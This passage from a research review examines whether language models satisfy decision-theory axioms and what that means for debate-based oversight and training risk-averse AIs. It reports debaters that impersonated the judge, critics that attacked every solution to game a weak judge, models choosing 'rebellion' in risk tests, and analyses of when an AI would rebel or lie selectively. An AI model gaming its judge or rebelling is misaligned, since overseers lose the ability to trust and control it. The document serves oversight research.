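Suppose a model has one ranking and adds independent noise to its score for each item. If it picks A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, it must pick A over C at least as often as it makes the more frequent of those two choices. The models broke this rule too often for chance to explain, even when the wording and order of the questions stayed the same. In one dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing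 the old woman rather than the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues propose that a model has several internally consistent rankings and draws one at random for each answer. This account often predicted new answers better than a single ranking did, though a single ranking was enough for Gemma 4 31B on three of the four topics.

None of these items was a lottery. Buchanan and Foster found few cycles in choices between investments, so the result may not extend to gambles. If it does, it would weaken some guarantees more than others. Suppose a model believes that an event is 75% likely, and behaves like the agent with square-root utility half the time and like the one with squared utility the other half. Under the quadratic rule it reports 69% in half of its answers and 100% in the rest, so even its average report, about 85%, is wrong. A guarantee that needs only dominance would still hold as long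 as each of the rankings respects dominance, because they would all put the same option first.

### The missing test of reduction

No published experiment appears to test directly whether language models reduce compound lotteries. This is a serious gap, because win-or-lose debate and payment in lottery tickets both depend on models doing so.

Existing tests come close to measuring how models choose between compound lotteries, but none does. *A Pilot Evaluation* calls its lotteries compound but describes them to ChatGPT as single draws, and Tak and colleagues also multiplied out the probabilities before asking. *STEER* (Raman, Amouyal and colleagues, 2024) tested 14 models of the time with questions on 49 elements of rational choice. Its lottery questions cover transitivity and independence.

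There is some indirect evidence that a trained model can satisfy reduction. When Qwen3-4B reasoned, it weighted probabilities almost exactly as stated, and an agent that does this reaches the same answer whether it multiplies out the stages of a gamble or evaluates them one at a time. But the gambles in that test had a single stage and explicit odds. A debater has to estimate how likely the opponent is to challenge each claim and how likely the judge is to accept it, and it may never combine the two estimates.

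A direct test could follow the design of *Reduction of Compound Lotteries with Objective Probabilities*. A model would choose between a 70% chance of a prize and the coin toss from the two-prize example, which wins outright on heads and gives a ticket with a 25% chance on tails. In a separate conversation, it would choose between the same 70% chance and a single draw with a 62.5% chance, which is the toss's overall chance of winning. If Ruth replaces tickets with their certainty equivalents, she picks the toss in the first conversation and the 70% chance in the second.

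This experiment would be easier to run on models than on people, because a model without memory can answer each question as if it were the only one.

*Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon* (2025) relaxes the reduction axiom by allowing an error of up to ε in the probabilities, which suggests a way to score the answers. If Ruth spreads her weights evenly within each quarter, she treats the coin toss like a single draw with a 76.6% chance, an error of about 14 percentage points. An error of that size could reverse her choice if honesty won the debate 60% of the time and lying 55%, but it would not matter if the figures were 99% and 1%.

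### Preferences that do not work as incentives

A model could pass all of these tests and still not act on its preferences when it writes a long answer. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in different countries or adopting different policies. They fitted a ranking to each model's choices in each of four domains. The rankings predicted 94.4% of held-out choices.

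They then asked the models to write competition entries, which were essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures, and translations. They told the model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. In each pair of prompts, the first included an outcome that the model ranked high and the second an outcome that it ranked low. A panel of other models compared the two texts without seeing these outcomes. The table shows how often the text from the first prompt won, excluding ties, along with the results of three further comparisons.

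| First prompt | Second prompt | First text wins |
|---|---|---|
| Promises a high-ranked outcome | Promises a low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Urges the model to do its best | Has no such plea | 76.8% |
| Calls the model "world-class" | Calls the model "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Promises a harmful outcome | Promises nothing | 40.5% |

The 51.2% is indistinguishable from chance, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a clear effect. A plea for effort had a clear effect in 25 of the 28, so the models could write better and the judges could detect the improvement. The models also responded to some consequences, since they wrote worse texts when a win would fund something harmful.

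Zhou and Ackerman's results do not show that rewards fail in training, because a training reward changes a model's weights whether or not the model has preferences. Their models received no reward, and no entry affected how they wrote the next one. The models may also have treated the sponsor as fictional.

The result weakens the link between lottery tests and oversight games. A speech in a debate is more like an essay than a choice between A and B. If a model's ranking of outcomes has no effect on its essays, its ranking of lotteries may have no effect on its speeches. Its behaviour in debate would then depend on what training had reinforced, and researchers would have to measure that in debates.

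### Does a model have one attitude to risk?

Correcting a scoring rule for a model's attitude to risk works only if the attitude measured in one task carries over to another.

Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, found that a model's attitude to risk often stays consistent across tasks. Six models steered a drone, assessed hospital patients and allocated investments. In each task, a model first rated the danger and then chose how cautiously to act, which let the researchers separate its attitude to risk from its view of the facts. Five of the six kept nearly the same place in the order from most cautious to boldest. Grok 4 was the boldest with the drone and the most cautious in the other tasks. With Grok 4 included, the order in the drone task did not correlate significantly with the order in the others, so the evidence for stability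 comes from the other five models.

In *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs*, Fish, Sosa and Murthy (2026) gave 54 models questionnaires about risk and choices between lotteries and sure payments. They also asked the models for advice on real dilemmas that people had written, such as whether to retrain for a new career, and another model judged how risky the advice was. A model's questionnaire answers predicted the riskiness of its advice, but its lottery choices did not. In a companion experiment, people's questionnaire answers also predicted their preferences about advice, while their lottery choices did not.

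The two studies are compatible, because a model may tend to be cautious whenever it discusses a realistic situation but treat a lottery as an arithmetic problem. A scoring rule lies somewhere between a realistic situation and a lottery, and neither study included one. A designer who wanted to correct for risk aversion would therefore have to measure it under the scoring rule itself.

### Training models to avoid risk

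In *Risk-Averse AIs*, Thornley and MacAskill (2026) argue for making AIs risk averse to limit the damage if they turn out to have the wrong goals. An AI that is risk neutral about resources and has a 50% chance of taking over the universe would cooperate only if offered more than half of it, whereas an AI with sharply diminishing marginal utility would cooperate for far less.

Their main example is an AI that values wealth of *w* dollars at

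*u*(*w*) = 1 − e^(−0.01*w*).

Suppose an AI's utility cannot exceed 1, and it thinks that a rebellion has a 50% chance of success and that people have a 51% chance of keeping a promise to pay it. Rebellion is then worth at most 0.5 to the AI, however much it could gain. A promised payment of about $394 is worth slightly more, so the AI cooperates. The argument fails if the AI is more confident of winning than of being paid. It also assumes that promised payments motivate the AI, which Zhou and Ackerman's results give some reason to doubt in current models.

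Developers could safely train a model only on small gambles, while the dangerous choices would involve enormous stakes. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, tested whether risk aversion learned on small gambles carries over to large ones. They trained Qwen3-8B on gambles with prizes of up to $100, then offered it choices with astronomical prizes, where the safe option represented cooperating and the risky one represented rebelling. The model chose the safe option about 2% of the time before training and about 70% of the time after training with the best methods, which used worked examples.

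*Can risk aversion learned at low stakes generalize*, the researchers' post about the study, calls the results encouraging but insufficient, because even the best models rebelled about a third of the time. In a forum discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs*, a co-author of that paper also expressed doubt that risk aversion would carry over this far in a badly misaligned AI.

In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) described a risk-averse character in plain language and trained four models to behave as if that description were always in their prompt. They then changed the form of the test, for example by making the model act through a software tool. The best versions of the two Qwen models chose the intended option in 90% and 95% of cases, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained on the original question format. On the two Gemma models, training on that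 format worked at least as well.

The degree of caution was hard to control. The larger Gemma model was too cautious on every gamble designed to test whether it had learned the right degree. All four models also became more inclined to choose immediate rewards.

### Paying a risk-averse model for honesty

A model trained this way would misreport its beliefs under an ordinary scoring rule. Suppose Thornley and MacAskill's example AI believes that an event is 75% likely, and the overseer pays it in dollars by the quadratic rule. The distortion depends on the size of the payments:

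| Largest possible payment | Best report |
|---|---|
| $1 | 74.9% |
| $100 | 67.8% |
| $1,000 | 54.6% |

Small payments keep the AI nearly honest here, but not honest enough for the prover-estimator debate theorem. In the earlier example, the estimator faces a 1 in 8 chance of losing 0.875 points and otherwise gains 0.125. Even if a point is worth only $1, this AI would give up about 0.0005 points on average to avoid the gamble, while the theorem allows a shortfall of only 0.00004.

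The conflict arises only if the model treats its score as a resource. Thornley and MacAskill want AIs to be cautious about resources such as money and computing power, but a training algorithm that averages scores will do so regardless of the model's attitude to money. A developer who pays a deployed forecaster in real resources, as they propose for AI labour in general, would face the conflict.

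Paying in lottery tickets avoids the distortion from diminishing utility, which has no effect when there are only two prizes. Thornley and MacAskill's ideal AI maximises expected utility, so it also satisfies reduction of compound lotteries and would report 75%. An AI that was cautious because it gave extra weight to bad outcomes, as Ruth does, would not be guaranteed to do either. Tak and colleagues' frightened models refused every gamble, which could reflect either diminishing utility or extra weight on bad outcomes, so a developer would need to test for reduction to tell whether training had produced the right kind of caution.

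## Debate as a training reward: what the experiments found

Experiments that reward language models for convincing a judge resemble the setting of the guarantees more closely than choices between two described gambles do. If such a reward does not produce honest answers, the failure may lie in the reward link, the ranking link or the play link.

### Whether the judge rewards the truth

The simplest way to test the rewards is without training on them, as Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery did in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025). They told a model to argue for the true answer to a question and, in a separate run, for a false one. The *agent score difference* is log *p* − log *q*, where *p* is the probability the judge gives the true answer after the model argues for it, and *q* is the probability the judge gives the false answer after the model argues for that one.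 If *p* is 0.8 and *q* is 0.6, the difference is about 0.29.

The two probabilities come from different runs, so they can add up to more than 1. A judge who believes everything gives each answer 100%, so the difference between the two is zero. Earlier experiments measured the judge's accuracy instead, and this judge would look excellent by that measure as long as the model was truthful. Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for the correct answer more than 90% of the time when it could choose its side.

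The experiment used 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o mini as the judge and three stronger models as debaters. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues calculated their reported figures with squared errors instead of logarithms to avoid infinite scores.

 Expanding the squares reduces that version to 2(*p* − *q*), so half of each score is the gap between the two probabilities.

| Protocol | What the judge hears | Score difference | Gap in percentage points |
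|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Both sides | 1.37 to 1.42 | 68 to 71 |
| Judge alone | Nothing | 1.24 | 62 |
| Single argument | One side | 1.23 | 61 |
| Consultancy | One side, which also answers the judge's questions | 0.28 to 0.37 | 14 to 18 |

A positive gap means that an agent rewarded by the judge's belief in its answer does better, on average, by always telling the truth than by always lying. But the agent could also lie selectively. Suppose the judge's belief is always 70% when the agent tells the truth, but when it lies, 95% on half the questions and 30% on the rest. The average gap is then 7.5 points in favour of truth, yet an agent that can tell the two halves apart will still lie on the first. An agent that can't tell them apart will also lie if its utility is the square of the judge's belief, because lying then has an expected utility of 0.496, compared with 0.49 for telling the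 truth. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues recommend that later work also look at the worst gaps.

Debate does not always improve the rewards. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of debater and judge on programming problems and grid puzzles, against a baseline in which a model defended its own answer without a critic. In three pairs, adding a critic raised the judge's score for telling right answers from wrong ones by 7 to 16 points, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. In these pairs, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge checked its objections. Adding a critic made no clear difference in the other two pairs, where the critic was no better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge did less checking once a critic had spoken.

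### Training debaters to win

Rewards that favour truth before training may stop doing so once debaters learn to exploit the judge. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained Llama 3 8B to debate questions about short stories. The judge, a fine-tuned GPT-4 Turbo, saw only the passages that the debaters quoted. Training the debaters raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points. When a model was trained to persuade the judge without an opponent, the judge's accuracy showed no clear trend. The debate result shows that the judge stayed reliable, but because the experimenters assigned the sides, it does not show that a debater would choose the true answer.

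Arnesen and colleagues also compared several rewards based on the judge's confidence, including its logarithm. They averaged the confidence over the possible endings of the debate before taking the logarithm, so the comparison doesn't test attitudes to risk. Suppose one speech leads to 60% confidence after either of two equally likely endings, and another leads to 95% after one and 30% after the other. The second speech has the higher average, 62.5%, and therefore the higher logarithm. If they had taken the logarithm of the confidence after each ending and then averaged, the first speech would have scored higher, as it would for a risk-averse debater.

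Kenton and colleagues trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The same model played Alice, who solved the problem and chose her own answer, and Bob, who criticised her solution. Peak accuracy on new problems was 72.6% when Alice trained alone, 74.7% with debate and 77.3% when she trained on the correct answers. Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training alone and training on the correct answers. It also kept accuracy near its peak as training continued, which matters more in practice because a developer without the answers cannot tell when to stop training.

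Without Bob, Alice learned to insert remarks that impersonated the judge or an opponent. About 90% of her solutions contained such remarks by the time training was 30% complete. She did not develop these habits when trained with Bob. Bob conceded often at first but rarely later, even when his prompt told him to confirm correct solutions. In a post about the work, Kenton and colleagues say they accept this because a developer would keep only Alice's first answer. But Bob also tried to sway the judge with capital letters and claims of catastrophic flaws. The researchers had to limit the length of his critiques because accuracy collapsed in early runs without a limit.

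Training therefore did not make both debaters honest, but the rewards did affect behavior. When the prompt told Alice to give wrong answers, she learned to ignore that instruction and reached about the same peak accuracy as before.

The researchers matched each version of Alice with slightly earlier and later versions of Bob to see whether the debaters were still finding better replies. Both improved at first. After about 40% of training, neither improved consistently, and they showed no clear sign of cycling between strategies. This suggests that play had settled, but the test compared each debater only with versions that training produced. Buhl and colleagues' safety case requires that no other policy would do much better.

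A further experiment trained Bob using the correct answers. He learned to classify Alice's solutions well, but made slow progress when he had to convince the judge of the right verdict. An inability to recognise mistakes therefore doesn't fully explain his difficulty. The judge may have been too hard to persuade, or its verdicts too noisy to learn from.

Kenton and colleagues contrast their findings with a concurrent research update on reinforcement learning in debate games. That work, also on mathematics, trained Qwen3-30B debaters using the verdicts of a smaller judge, Llama 3.1 8B, as the reward. The debater proposing solutions became more accurate than a model trained without a critic, but less accurate than one trained on the correct answers. The critic learned to attack every solution in harsh language, and the judge rejected more and more correct solutions.

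Accuracy can rise while the judge gets worse because training responds to differences in reward between answers. Suppose the judge at first accepts 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, but a harsher critic lowers these rates to 30% and 10%. The judge now rejects most right answers, but it still accepts them more often than wrong ones, so an algorithm that averages rewards still favours them. The evidence from this experiment is preliminary because the main comparison used one random seed. The starting model could also already solve most of the problems, so the experimenters limited its reasoning to 768 tokens.

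### Selecting arguments instead of training

When training fails, it is hard to tell whether the rewards were wrong or the model learned poorly. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, avoided this problem in 2026 by using best-of-*n* selection instead of training. This method draws *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest score. For each of 28 questions in programming, formal proof and grid puzzles, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique. A weaker Qwen model estimated the probability that each solution was correct, given the arguments about it. The experimenters could then strengthen either debater by selecting from more of its answers.

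On the programming questions, selecting the solutions the judge liked best made Alice win more often but lowered her accuracy. Adding a critique, without any selection, removed this effect. Selecting the strongest of ten critiques made almost no further difference to accuracy in any of the three subjects. Rebuttals helped with programming and puzzles but reduced accuracy in formal proof.

These results suggest that Bob may not need to play a best response. Kenton and colleagues concluded the opposite, because early runs with a fixed critic did no better than training Alice alone. Both findings could be right, since reinforcement learning gives Alice many chances to learn to beat a fixed critic, while picking the best of ten or twenty answers puts much less pressure on the critic. Arcadia Alignment's estimates were also too noisy to rule out a small benefit from a stronger critic.

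### A prover that hardly changed

The most negative result concerns prover-estimator debate. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained two copies of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, one as prover and one as estimator, on reading comprehension questions about long passages. GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0 judged the final subclaims. Training lasted up to 100 rounds. The estimator trained on its quadratic score every round, but the prover trained with GRPO only every fifth round, so it had at most about 20 updates.

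The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and its score fluctuated without clearly improving. The prover's average reward was mostly negative. Versions with 3 and 8 billion parameters did little better, though the larger one trained for only 120 rounds, which took four days. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter version, the subclaims were barely related to the claims they were meant to support, and the estimates stayed near 50%.

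Guan and Hou conclude that the players converged to degenerate strategies because of a structural mismatch between the game's incentives and gradient-based training. Their measurements suggest instead that the prover barely learned. Its KL divergence from the original model stayed almost flat, and it did not earn the positive rewards expected of a prover that had learned to exploit the estimator. Guan and Hou themselves list small models, limited computing power and shallow debates among the likely reasons for the lack of learning, and say that the results do not refute the theory.

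The experiment also changed the game in ways that matter for the theorem:

- In the original, the estimator loses whatever the prover gains. Here, it trained to match the judge's labels.
- The original prover has to say whether an estimate is too high or too low, and the possible rewards grow each round. Guan and Hou's description of their game includes neither rule.
- The theorem requires arguments that survive small errors in the estimates. Guan and Hou instead took a majority vote of several checks on each final subclaim, which makes the judge more reliable but does not make the argument more stable.

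Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the prover's average payoff will stay below a known threshold if the debaters cannot break questions into stable subclaims that they can answer. A model that cannot write relevant subclaims should therefore earn low rewards even in the original game. The experiment is good evidence that small models do not learn this game quickly, but weak evidence that larger ones could not. Kenton and colleagues' debaters did learn to follow their rewards, although in a simpler game.

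### Telling a violated axiom from a failure to learn

None of these experiments varied how the learner ranked uncertain rewards, so none could show that a violated axiom had caused a dishonest answer.

| Experiment | Link it mainly tests | Why it does not isolate the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues, Elasky and colleagues | Reward | No model learned from the rewards |
| Arnesen and colleagues | Reward, as debaters improve | The reward functions they compared ranked speeches in the same order |
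| Kenton and colleagues | Reward and play | They used one proprietary training algorithm throughout |
| Research update on debate games | Reward and play | The training objective stayed the same |
| Arcadia Alignment | Reward, and play by the critic | Selection always used the average score |
| Guan and Hou | Play | The prover hardly changed |

Researchers could run such a test on Arcadia Alignment's data without any new debates. Suppose one solution has a 60% chance of winning against every critique, and another has a 95% chance against half of them and 30% against the rest. Selecting by average score would favor the second, which has a 62.5% chance of winning overall. The agent that squares probabilities and evaluates one stage at a time values the first at 0.36 and the second at about 0.29, so it prefers the first. Researchers could reselect solutions using this agent's ranking. Because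 the solutions, critiques and judge would stay the same, any change in accuracy would come from the ranking.

Researchers could run a similar test in training by starting with a model that already answers honestly and defends its answers well, then training it further with two versions of the debate reward. One would use the judge's score unchanged, and the other would transform each score before the algorithm averages it, to imitate an agent that likes or dislikes risk. If the model stayed honest under the first version but began to lie under the second, a failure to discover honesty could not explain the lying, because the model was honest at the start.
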